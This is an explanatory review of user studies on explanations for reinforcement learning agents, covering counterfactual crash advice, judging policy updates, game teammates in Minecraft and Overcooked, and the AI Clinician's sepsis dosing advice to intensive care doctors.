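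Suppose the car speeds up, carries on for two steps, speeds up again, and then carries on into the back of a lorry. ACTER might consider these alternatives:

| Alternative | Prevents the original crash | Actions changed | Recency score | Avoids a crash in varied traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down 1 step before | No | 1 | 0.07 | |
| Move right 2 steps before | Yes | 1 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Slow down 3 and 2 steps before | Yes | 2 | 0.33 | 95% |
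| Slow down 5 steps before | Yes | 1 | 0.33 | 65% |

ACTER rejects slowing down at the last step because that fails. It also rejects slowing down five steps before the crash, because moving right needs the same number of changes, comes later and is safer. ACTER shows the user the other two options, moving right and slowing down twice, and lets them choose. Moving right needs fewer changes, but slowing down twice is more likely to work.

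ACTER finds these alternatives with an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II. It starts with 50 slightly altered copies of the original sequence, then combines and mutates them to produce new ones. It keeps the best of the old and new sequences and, when several are equally good, favours those that least resemble the rest. After five rounds, it has tried roughly 300 of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences, so the crash may have been avoidable even if it finds no solution.

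The trained car crashed in 247 of 1,000 drives, and ACTER found an alternative for 89% of the crashes. The best of five simpler methods, which changed only one action, found one for 53%. ACTER's alternatives had an average 85% chance of avoiding a crash in varied traffic. ACTER needs a simulator that can repeat the same traffic, which a developer may have but the owner of a real car would not.

### Advice that people liked but could not use

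Gajcin and Dusparic tested the explanations with 60 people recruited online. One group studied ten crashes with ACTER's alternative actions. The other studied the same kind of examples but learned only which action to change, not its replacement. Everyone then saw new crashes without explanations and had to identify the action to change and a replacement that would have prevented the crash. The researchers dropped one of the ten test questions because of a display error.

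| | With alternative actions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

If each group had 30 people, as the percentages suggest, the groups differed by one answer out of 270 on the first measure and four on the second. Yet people who saw the alternatives rated the explanations significantly more useful, detailed and actionable. They also reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent, which could lead them to make wrong corrections without checking them.

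The first comparison had little chance of favouring ACTER, because both groups had learned which action to change in the examples. Every group received explanations, so we cannot tell whether either kind helped.

Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was too complex for non-experts, who had to connect several states and actions with an outcome. The test also required people to apply what they had learned to new crashes, even though slowing down two steps earlier might prevent one crash but not another. A user trying to correct a particular crash would normally have the explanation of that crash. The researchers also chose test crashes with only one successful alternative, so people could not benefit from ACTER's ability to suggest several.

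Lack of expertise is unlikely to be the whole reason. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, 70 non-experts watched agents fail to make coffee in a simulated world because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. People who saw only snapshots of the failure identified the cause 26.5% of the time, while those who also saw generated images of what the world should have looked like did so 64.9% of the time. The second group could see the explanation while they answered and could compare two pictures to find the difference, which is much easier than working out a new sequence of actions.

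The form of ACTER's explanation may also have mattered. It shows that moving right would have prevented the crash, but not that the crash happened because the car was closing too fast on a slow lorry. People might have been able to apply that reason to other crashes. An experiment could test this by adding reasons to ACTER's advice and comparing people's answers on the original crash and on new ones.

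### Judging whether a correction worked

Even a sensible correction can make an agent worse, because the agent may learn the right action in one place and then apply it where it does harm. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied whether people notice when this happens.

The researchers' agent moved around a grid, gaining 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants watched the agent on one board and replaced any action they disagreed with. The program then updated the agent by choosing from six policies, trained in advance with different preferences, rather than by retraining it. Among the policies close to the current one, it chose the one that best matched all the participant's corrections so far. This let the researchers calculate exactly whether each update had helped.

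The process ran for five rounds, and 280 people were included in the analysis. After each correction, they received one of four kinds of information:

- The control group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the program adopted the new policy automatically.
- The same-board group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- The random-board group saw both policies on a board picked at random from a set of 18.
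- The salient-contrast group saw both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

Everyone except the control group then chose which policy to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent better or worse.

When an update had made the agent worse, the salient-contrast group correctly kept the old policy 72.7% of the time, and the same-board group 42.0%. When the update had helped, the salient-contrast group was only slightly better at judging the agent's overall performance. The same-board group was better at judging whether the agent had improved on the corrected board.

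Solomon and colleagues attribute the errors to people's tendency to assume that feedback always helps. The same-board display may also have misled people. Suppose a correction leads to a policy that collects an extra green ball on the original board but takes five more steps, for a net gain of 1.5 points. On another board, the new policy crosses two lava tiles to reach a green ball and loses 4 points. Someone who sees only the first board has good reason to accept the update. A salient contrast would show the second board, where the harm is obvious.

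The experiment cannot separate the effect of assuming improvement from the effect of misleading evidence. The control group could have been used to measure the assumption, but its members never made a choice. The researchers also appear to have treated individual choices as independent in their tests, even though each person made several. This would make the results look more certain than they are, although the gap of about 31 percentage points is large.

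The salient-contrast group also ended with better agents than the control and random-board groups. In the last stage, participants could earn a bonus by playing a game themselves or letting their agent play. The salient-contrast group was the only one in which people who relied on their agents had significantly better agents than people who did not. This difference is a direct sign of appropriate trust, which many of the earlier studies measured only with ratings.

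Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three kinds of demonstration. People rated the same-board display higher than salient contrasts for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55). That rating was fair, since the display showed the effect of their feedback where they had given it. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both boards.

Salient contrasts would be harder to use outside the laboratory, because the program used the correct reward function to find the board with the largest difference in score. A program that had this function could calculate the average score and reject a harmful update without asking anyone. In practice, people give feedback because the program doesn't have an exact description of what they want. A designer could instead show situations where the two policies act most differently and let the user decide which behaviour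 is better.

The largest difference can also be unrepresentative. If a new policy gained 5 points on one board and lost 1 point on each of the other 17, showing only the board with the largest difference would suggest a clear improvement, even though the agent had become worse overall. Adding a few random boards would reduce this risk.

### Editing an explanation to repair the agent

ACTER's participants could not act on what they learned, and those in the policy-update study gave corrections without receiving any reasons for the agent's actions. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes an earlier system that combines explanation and correction, letting users repair an agent by editing the sentence that explains its behaviour.

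The agent plays a copy of the video game Super Mario Bros. A user pauses the game, rewinds to just before a mistake and asks "why" or "why not". The program answers by filling in a template with the action, its goal, how safe it is and two features of the situation. For example, an answer might be that the agent runs right to make progress because the space ahead is empty and the enemy is far away. If the agent keeps running into enemies, the user can use menus to change the action to "jump right" and the goal to "kill an enemy".

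The program then creates a small practice area that matches the features in the edited sentence. The agent begins each attempt with the suggested action. After that, it mostly follows its old policy, but takes random actions 20% of the time, a rate that rises by 5 percentage points after each failure. The user's goal is the only source of reward. Practice normally ends after three successes, and the program then copies the new behaviour into every state that matches the sentence. A repair takes between 5 and 30 seconds.

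Arzate Cruz and Igarashi tested the system with 13 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning, although most had a background in computer science. All of them had played the game before. The researchers designed a level in which the agent would fail at three points:

| Result | Participants |
|---|---|
| Repaired the agent well enough to finish the level | 12 of 13 (92.3%) |
| Made every change they wanted | 8 of 13 (61.5%) |
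| Preferred to ask only "why not" questions | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |

Repairing the three faults took an average of 24.67 minutes. Some users also taught the agent new styles of play. Users who could not make all the changes they wanted were limited by the features in the menus and by the program's focus on the next two seconds of play.

These results show that people without specialist training could repair the agent, but not that the explanations helped, because nobody used the same menus without them. Familiarity with the game may have been enough, since an experienced player already knows to jump over an enemy. The researchers also trained eight other agents with altered reward functions. Training took 3 to 7 hours per agent, and none of them stopped running into enemies below coins. That comparison supports the repair method, but it doesn't test whether the explanations helped people use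 it.

The evaluation also did not show whether the repairs caused problems elsewhere. Because a repair applies to every state that matches the sentence, teaching the agent to jump at a distant enemy could make it jump into a pit on another level. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi acknowledge that contradictory repairs can produce unwanted behaviour and suggest letting users limit a repair to one place. The interface could also show the old and repaired agents side by side in the matching states where their actions differ most, so users could reject a harmful repair before it took effect.

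## Explanations from a teammate during play

The people who repaired the Super Mario agent could pause the game, read an explanation and think about what to change, but someone working alongside an agent has to keep working while explanations appear. An explanation helps only if the person can understand it in time to act differently. In a shared kitchen, for example, "I'll get the plate" is useful only if it comes before the listener has picked up a plate too.

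People can have very little time to use a teammate's explanation during play. In *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication*, Lee, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paired people with a robot arm to return table tennis balls. Either partner could hit a ball that landed in a shared zone, and the person had about 0.6 seconds to decide whether to leave it to the robot. In some rounds, a speaker on the arm called out a phrase such as "Mine" whenever the robot was about to attempt a ball. These calls significantly reduced the team's performance (p = 0.037) and people's sense of safety (p = 0.009).

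### Building a house with a Minecraft agent

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied slower teamwork in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. Each team had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces. The agent could chop wood, mine stone, craft some items and leave spare materials in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The person could see the agent's view of the game next to their own.

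The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand instead of training it. One small decision tree predicted what the person was doing, and another used that prediction to choose the agent's next action. They used a different action tree for each of the five stages of construction. After a pilot with 30 people, they adjusted the trees to make the agent more helpful.

They compared a display with no explanation, one with a short status message such as "Chop Birch Wood", and one that showed the decision tree with the active branch highlighted.

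In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted to ask about the state of the game, how the agent made decisions and what it would do next. Both explanations helped people understand the agent's decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions. The tree could directly show the answers to some questions, such as what would make the agent mine cobblestone, so the test partly measured whether people remembered the display.

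The second experiment tested whether explanations helped people build. Its 30 participants had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each participant built the house alone, then three times with the agent, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told them they were playing with three different agents, although the policy was the same each time. Half the participants saw information about both of the agent's trees, and half saw only the part that chose its actions.

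The researchers divided people into 17 experts and 13 novices because their solo building times fell into two clusters. The novices were slower players, not beginners. They finished significantly faster with status messages than with either no explanation or the decision tree. The experts finished significantly slower with explanations than without. Experts were also slower when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing. The tree had best helped people predict the agent, but it did not help either group build faster.

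### What a message costs the player

Paleja and colleagues suggest that novices could use a brief message to plan around the agent, but that the tree took too much of their attention. Experts already expected the agent to behave helpfully, so the explanations gave them little new information and distracted them.

Suppose that a useful message saves ten seconds by preventing a wasted trip, such as going to chop wood that the agent is already collecting:

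| Player and display | Chance of preventing a wasted trip | Average time saved | Time spent reading | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, status message | 20% | 2 s | 1 s | 1 s saved |
| Novice, decision tree | 25% | 2.5 s | 4 s | 1.5 s lost |
| Expert, status message | 5% | 0.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s lost |

A message that helps a less experienced player can slow down an expert, who would have avoided most of the wasted trips anyway. *GOMA* (2024) describes a cooking-game assistant that accounts for this trade-off by assigning a penalty to each message as well as to the players' actions.

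The evidence for this account of the Minecraft results is indirect. Participants' questionnaires showed no significant difference in workload between the displays, and the experiment did not measure how long people spent reading. The researchers also chose the boundary between novices and experts after looking at the building times, and both groups were small. Overload was a similarly plausible but unproven explanation for the trouble people had with saliency maps and reward bars together.

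Although explanations slowed the experts down, participants as a whole rated the agent with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent with no explanation, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

Writing the policy by hand guaranteed that the trees were accurate and small enough to fit on the screen. A later experiment, reported in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), used reinforcement learning to train agents whose policies were decision trees. The agents played Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve as many soups as possible. The 50 participants, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each of two kitchens.

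People who studied the agent's tree between rounds, without the time pressure of play, did not score significantly differently from people who played with the same agent but never saw its tree. Removing the time pressure was therefore not enough to make the explanation useful. A group that could edit the tree scored significantly higher than both in one of the two kitchens.

The learned trees ended in only two or three possible outcomes, so there was little for people to discover. The tree agents also played worse than a neural network. With simulated partners in the more complex kitchen, the tree agent averaged 171 points and the network 295. People who played with the unexplained network also scored higher than those who could only view the tree. Choosing a simpler policy so that people can read it may therefore hurt performance more than the explanation helps.

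### Turning a learned policy's choices into messages

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) also used Overcooked, but with a learned policy that separates its readable choices from its detailed movements. The policy's design came from *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025).

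The policy has two levels. An upper network, the Manager, chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. A lower network, the Worker, chooses individual moves. During training, the Worker earns 1 point for completing the subtask it was given and loses 1 for doing something else. The Manager earns the game's reward of 20 points per soup. The Manager chooses again at every time step, even if the Worker has not finished, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that this improved performance.

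Fernandes and Sardinha generated messages by inserting the Manager's choice into a template. If the Manager chose to place an onion in the pot, the message might be "Now I'll place an onion in the pot". This needs no surrogate model or human commentary, because the message contains the same subtask that directs the Worker. The message gives the agent's immediate aim, but not why the Manager chose it.

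In a pilot with eight graduate students, the program produced a message at every time step. The students could not follow or respond to the messages and concentrated on the game instead. The Manager's choice often changed briefly even when the agent was steadily carrying out a task, so many messages contained nothing the player could act on.

The researchers replaced the constant messages with four triggers:

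| Trigger | When it produces a message | Start of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The player is on the agent's target square or close to its path | "Excuse me, I want to…" |
| Critical path | The agent chooses an essential subtask, such as adding the last onion | "I'll…" |
| Distance | The agent has travelled a set number of squares since the last message | "I'm going to…" |
| Subtask change | The Manager switches to a new subtask | "Now I'll…" |

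The program waited at least six seconds between messages, which limited an 80-second session to 14 messages. But the game ran at ten steps per second, so the Manager could make 60 more choices before the next message corrected or replaced the last one. The pause could also block an urgent message if the players got in each other's way just after a routine update.

### Scores with text, speech and no explanation

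Fernandes and Sardinha analysed data from 38 people, who each played four sessions of a game set in a kitchen with a long counter in the middle. One group received no explanations. Another saw each explanation for four seconds in a bar at the bottom of the game, and a third heard the same explanations through their browser's text-to-speech system.

| | No explanation | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
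| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Estimated score in session 1 | 118 | 101 | 99 |
| Estimated score in session 4 | 132 | 125 | 133 |
| Working bond with the agent, out of 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The estimates for sessions 1 and 4 assume that each group improved at a steady rate.

Together, the two groups with explanations averaged 114 points, compared with 125 for people without them (p = 0.136). They improved by 9.3 points per session, compared with 4.6 (p = 0.087), but neither difference was statistically significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent faster. However, people with explanations scored an estimated 18 points lower in the first session, so they had more room to improve. The messages may have distracted them at first, or those groups may have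 had weaker players by chance. By the last session, they had nearly caught up with the group without explanations.

The sample could reliably detect only large effects. Fernandes and Sardinha calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.86 standard deviations between people with and without explanations, which is about 18 points, or nearly one soup per session. The observed difference of 11 points was 0.51 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 60 people in each of two groups. The scores for text and speech would have had to differ by about 26 points for the study to distinguish them.

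The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. A large immediate benefit is therefore unlikely, but the results cannot show whether explanations hurt performance or made no difference.

Participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Fernandes and Sardinha note that the lower scores with explanations are consistent with the slower building by Minecraft experts. But the study had no group of novices, so it could not test whether experience explained the lower scores.

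Another kind of explanation did improve scores in Overcooked. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network on recordings of an agent to predict its next three moves. They drew the predictions on the board as arrows from the agent's character. The 87 participants saw these predictions, random predictions or none.

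The network's predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, players usually divided the work so that they rarely crossed paths, and the predictions made no significant difference. Random arrows did not help, so the benefit came from the information rather than from having something extra on the screen. The predictions helped without being perfect; they were right between 60% and 87% of the time, depending on the kitchen and the agent.

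The arrows appeared where people were already looking and showed whether the two characters were about to collide. By contrast, one person in Fernandes and Sardinha's text group focused so closely on the middle of the screen that they noticed the messages only in the last session. Placement may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but Wang and colleagues also had more participants and ran the game at half the speed, which gave people longer to respond.

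### Spoken intentions that the agent did not keep

The clearest result in Fernandes and Sardinha's study was that people who heard the messages rated their working bond with the agent significantly lower than people who read them or had no explanation. Working bond is a self-report measure of how people felt about the agent as a partner. The overall difference between the three groups (p = 0.003) met the stricter threshold of 0.0038 that the researchers set because they had tested 13 scales. Ratings did not differ significantly between the text and no-explanation groups.

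Fernandes and Sardinha argue that speech makes the agent seem like a partner, so people hear "I'll get the soup" as a commitment. The Manager has no plan, and may choose a different subtask at the next step, a tenth of a second later. If it had a 2% chance of abandoning the announced subtask at each step, the chance that it was still pursuing that subtask would be 67% after two seconds and 30% after six. The message would accurately reflect the Manager's choice when it appeared, but would be a poor predictor of what the agent did next.

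One participant described this problem directly, writing that in the last two sessions the agent repeatedly announced one action and then took another, but this person was in the text group. In the speech group, one participant had expected to become more synchronised with the agent but felt "blocked by the AI more with each successive run". Another thought the agent did cooperate, but complained that they couldn't tell it to act differently. These comments show that people wanted better coordination, but not that the agent's failure to do what it announced caused the low ratings.

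The blocking may also have come from the agent's training. Fernandes and Sardinha trained their Manager by having it play with a copy of itself, and they cite earlier work in which agents trained only with other agents failed badly alongside people. All three groups had the same agent, so its training alone cannot explain the difference in ratings, but messages such as "Excuse me" may have drawn attention to the blocking.

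Speech may have lowered the bond simply because people could overlook the text but had to listen to every repeated or badly timed remark. The computer voice also varied in quality between browsers, and an unpleasant voice could have lowered the ratings even if the agent had done everything it announced. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the voice from the effect they propose.

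The text and speech groups reported similar workloads, which suggests that speech did not overload people, but with only 24 people in those groups, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. People can also find a voice irritating without finding the task harder. One psychological theory is that speech pulls attention away from a visual task, and a competing theory is that hearing and vision draw on partly separate resources. Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt compared these theories in *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources* by having people enter phone numbers while steering a simulated vehicle. People entered the numbers better when they heard them than when they saw them. Speech may therefore be a good way to deliver information even if people dislike hearing it from a teammate.

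The table tennis experiment suggests that a robot's speech can do harm even when the robot does what it says. The robot attempted the balls it called, but its calls still reduced performance and perceived safety. However, the players had a fast-moving metal arm beside them, and the robot returned only 65% of the shared balls it called at its higher skill level and 30% at its lower one.

The review *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) also recommends that an agent's messages match its actions, and *CollabBench* (2026), a test of language models as teammates, counts a mismatch as a fault. Neither shows why the spoken messages in Overcooked lowered the bond.

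The recordings from Fernandes and Sardinha's study might provide some evidence. A researcher could count how often each participant's agent announced a subtask and then abandoned it. If this weakened the bond, participants who heard more of these abandoned announcements should have rated it lower. With ten people in the speech group, the analysis would detect only a strong relationship.

A new experiment could separate the explanations more clearly by using the same recorded voice in every speech condition and changing what the agent says or does:

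| Speech condition | If broken intentions lowered the bond | If speech is simply hard to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes each announced subtask unless it becomes impossible | The bond recovers | The bond stays low |
| The agent describes only the kitchen, such as "The soup is ready" | The bond recovers | The bond stays low |

Another group could see the original messages as text beside the agent's character, where they would be hard to miss. If the bond fell as much as it did with speech, noticing the messages would matter more than hearing a voice. The experiment would also need a silent agent that finished its subtasks, because people might prefer steadier play even without explanations.

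Fernandes and Sardinha recommend giving the Manager a longer planning horizon, so that its messages describe a plan it will follow. This could reduce the score, since Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that choosing again at every step worked better. A designer who cannot change the policy could instead delay each message until the Manager's choice has stayed the same for half a second, or replace "I'll serve the soup" with "Heading for the serving counter". The second wording describes what the agent is doing without implying that it will finish, but Fernandes and Sardinha did not test whether players would notice the difference.

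## Treatment recommendations explained to intensive care doctors

Intensive care doctors have more time to consider an agent's advice than the Overcooked players, who had seconds to use a message. The doctors also have years of training and the authority to refuse the advice, but a patient may die if they make the wrong choice, whereas players who misread a message lost only a few points. Much of the research on explaining advice to these doctors concerns the AI Clinician, an agent that recommends drug doses for sepsis.

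In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Doctors give fluids through a vein to raise the patient's blood pressure, and usually add drugs called vasopressors if fluids are not enough. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors still disagree about the right balance, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

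### Learning doses from hospital records

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained the agent on the records of 17,083 patients. The agent could not try out treatments, so it had to learn from what doctors had already done. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, and a program grouped blocks with similar measurements into 750 states. The agent has 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The return ranges from −100 to +100 and depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days.

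Suppose that doctors gave some patients in one group a low dose of fluid and others a high dose. Four hours later, each patient had moved to a better group, with a value of 80, or a worse one, with a value of 20:

| Dose | Moved to the better group | Moved to the worse group | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 30% | 62 |
| High | 50% | 50% | 50 |

The program picks the low dose. It chooses a dose for every other group in the same way, recalculates the groups' values and repeats these steps until none of its choices change.

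### Why the doses have no answer key

The low dose may look better only because doctors gave the high dose to patients who were already sicker. A doctor can see that a patient is grey and confused, but the program has only the recorded measurements. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls this a core problem for the field, because the records don't fully capture why the sickest patients receive different treatment.

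Nor can anyone look up what would have happened if a patient had received the agent's dose instead. Researchers usually estimate a policy's value by a method called weighted importance sampling:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Gᵢ is the return for patient i, and the weight wᵢ is larger if the doctors' doses were similar to the agent's. Few patients may have large weights. A five-day stay has 30 blocks, and if doctors had a 90% chance of matching the agent's dose in each block, independently of the others, only about 4% of patients who stayed that long would have received the agent's doses throughout.

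Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the agent's policy was better than the doctors', and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. But patients with unusual complications may be more likely both to die and to need unusual doses. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulation by Oberst and Sontag in which this kind of evaluation made a sepsis policy look good, but the policy performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator.

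A randomised trial could show whether the agent's advice saves lives on average, but not whether a particular dose was right. Veeva's trial listing *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to run the AI Clinician at the bedside in four British intensive care units, after tests in which off-duty doctors reviewed its advice.

### The same patients with and without advice

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how the AI Clinician's advice changed doctors' prescriptions. They recruited 86 intensive care doctors and prepared 24 patient cases from the hospital records. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients, the first four for practice. For the other 12, the doctors worked under four conditions, each with different patients:

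- With no advice, they saw only the patient's data.
- With other doctors' doses, they also saw a chart of what doctors had prescribed for patients in the same state.
- With AI advice, they saw the doses recommended by the AI Clinician.
- With explained AI advice, they saw those doses and five measurements that had helped to place the patient in that state.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses with those of doctors who had no advice:

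| Information shown | Average shift in fluid, ml per hour | Average shift in vasopressor, mcg/kg/min |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI advice | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| Explained AI advice | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's advice significantly changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the explanation did not increase its influence. A change in either direction counts as a positive shift, so ordinary disagreement between doctors would produce some shift even if the advice had no effect. That may be why a shift of 70 ml per hour was not significant.

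The experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the explanation. If the published standard deviations describe variation between the 24 patients, the explanation could plausibly have changed the fluid shift by anywhere from a decrease of about 45 ml per hour to an increase of about 35 ml per hour.

Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness on average. Their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, much as people's confidence did not predict their accuracy in the Ms. Pacman goal experiment. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may be an unreliable way to evaluate explanations for doctors.

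However, doctors can benefit from an explanation without following the advice closely. One doctor might find an explanation useful because it supports the recommended dose, and another because it reveals a reason to reject that dose. Both would rate the explanation equally highly, but one would move toward the recommended dose and the other away from it, so the lack of correlation does not show that the ratings were wrong.

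### An explanation of the group, not the dose

The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for their group. It could help a doctor see why the program had put the patient in that group, but not why the group should receive a particular dose. If a programming error had multiplied the recommended dose by ten, the explanation would have listed the same five measurements.

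The list also left out the measurements most likely to cast doubt on the advice. Suppose a patient's temperature and heart rate are typical of the group, but the patient has already received four litres more fluid than average. The explanation might list the first two and omit the fluid, even though the extra fluid is the best reason to question a recommendation to give more.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) later compared these two kinds of information. In the study, 25 doctors thought aloud while deciding how to treat difficult sepsis cases. Some saw a display of which features made a patient similar to earlier patients and which made the patient unusual. The researchers did not see the similar features influence anyone. For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan showed no current disease. Four of the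 five doctors who saw this spent extra time checking her heart function and decided that she could tolerate more fluid.

That is a small sample, and the display came from a program that finds similar patients, not from a reinforcement learning agent. But it suggests that explanations could direct a doctor's attention to something that needs checking, a use the prescription experiment did not test.

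In an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 clinicians four cases each, with recommendations from a retrained AI Clinician. One clinician could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. The chart explained only the state, meaning why the agent had put the patient in a particular group, but the clinician wanted to know why it recommended one treatment rather than the other.

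Clinicians still rated the AI as more useful with the chart than with a plain recommendation, by an average of 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. Everyone saw the plain recommendation first, so familiarity may have contributed to the higher rating. The clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time, whether or not they saw an explanation.

### Influence is not appropriate trust

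Researchers often measure the influence of advice with a simple formula:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml per hour, the agent recommends 300, and the doctor settles on 200, the influence is 0.5. Moving toward the recommendation helps the patient if 300 is a good dose, but could do harm if that dose is dangerous.

Suppose that researchers test three displays, and half of the advice is good:

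| Display | Influence of good advice | Influence of bad advice | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The explanation that exposes errors is better at building appropriate trust than the persuasive one, because it makes doctors more willing to follow good advice and less willing to follow bad advice. A researcher who looked only at average influence would choose the persuasive explanation.

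Nagendran and colleagues could not make this distinction in the prescription experiment because they could not classify each recommendation as good or bad. The explanation could have increased the influence of good advice and reduced that of bad advice by the same amount, so finding no extra influence on average does not show that it failed. A large increase in influence would not have shown that it helped patients either.

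### Dangerous advice in a simulated ward

The same research group then created some advice that most specialists would consider safe and some that most would consider unsafe. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each assessed six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors prescribed doses, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their prescriptions. They also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically.

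The researchers invented the recommendations. Four of the six were safe, and two involved extreme doses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. Four explanations appeared around each recommendation:

- a sentence comparing the action value of the recommended treatment with those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
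- the five most important measurements
- the three past cases that had most influenced the agent's training

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the advice. The nurse tried to talk each doctor out of one decision about unsafe advice. Two junior doctors who had stopped the advice then accepted it.

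If 1% of an agent's recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones in every 1,000. Some of those 287 decisions might be reasonable, since doctors often prefer different treatments, but the agent could do little good if doctors stopped so much of its safe advice.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used the recordings to test the common argument that explanations help because a doctor who receives unsafe advice will examine the explanation, notice something wrong with it and reject the advice. If so, doctors should look at explanations more when the advice is unsafe.

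Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, not a significant difference. Nagendran and colleagues write that the recommendation itself accounted for almost all of the extra attention. But if 94 and 75 are averages for each of the four explanations, the explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or 29%. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference reliably.

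Doctors did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice either. They may have recognised an extreme dose immediately from what they already knew about the patient. Their ratings of each explanation's usefulness also did not correlate with how often they looked at it, although a doctor may need only a glance to understand a useful explanation.

The researchers showed the same explanations for a patient whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not have learned from them that the dose had become dangerous. Every doctor also saw all four explanations, so we cannot tell how many unsafe recommendations doctors would have stopped without any explanation. The study shows that doctors can reject extreme advice, but it does not show whether a good explanation would help them reject advice that is less obviously wrong.

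Nagendran and colleagues suggest a fairer test with six conditions, in which safe or unsafe advice comes with a good explanation, a poor one or none. They also cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which explanations of any quality made advice more influential. If doctors react the same way, even an explanation that contains clear evidence of an error could lead them to follow bad advice.

### Improving advice that is only partly right

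Doctors can also follow only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, this was the most common pattern, seen in 12 of the 24 clinicians. For example, a clinician might give the recommended fluids but wait to see whether the patient responded before starting a vasopressor. Eleven clinicians mentioned bedside checks that could help them decide, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see how blood pressure responds. The agent had no access to these results, so an explanation could help by showing which missing information would most affect the decision.

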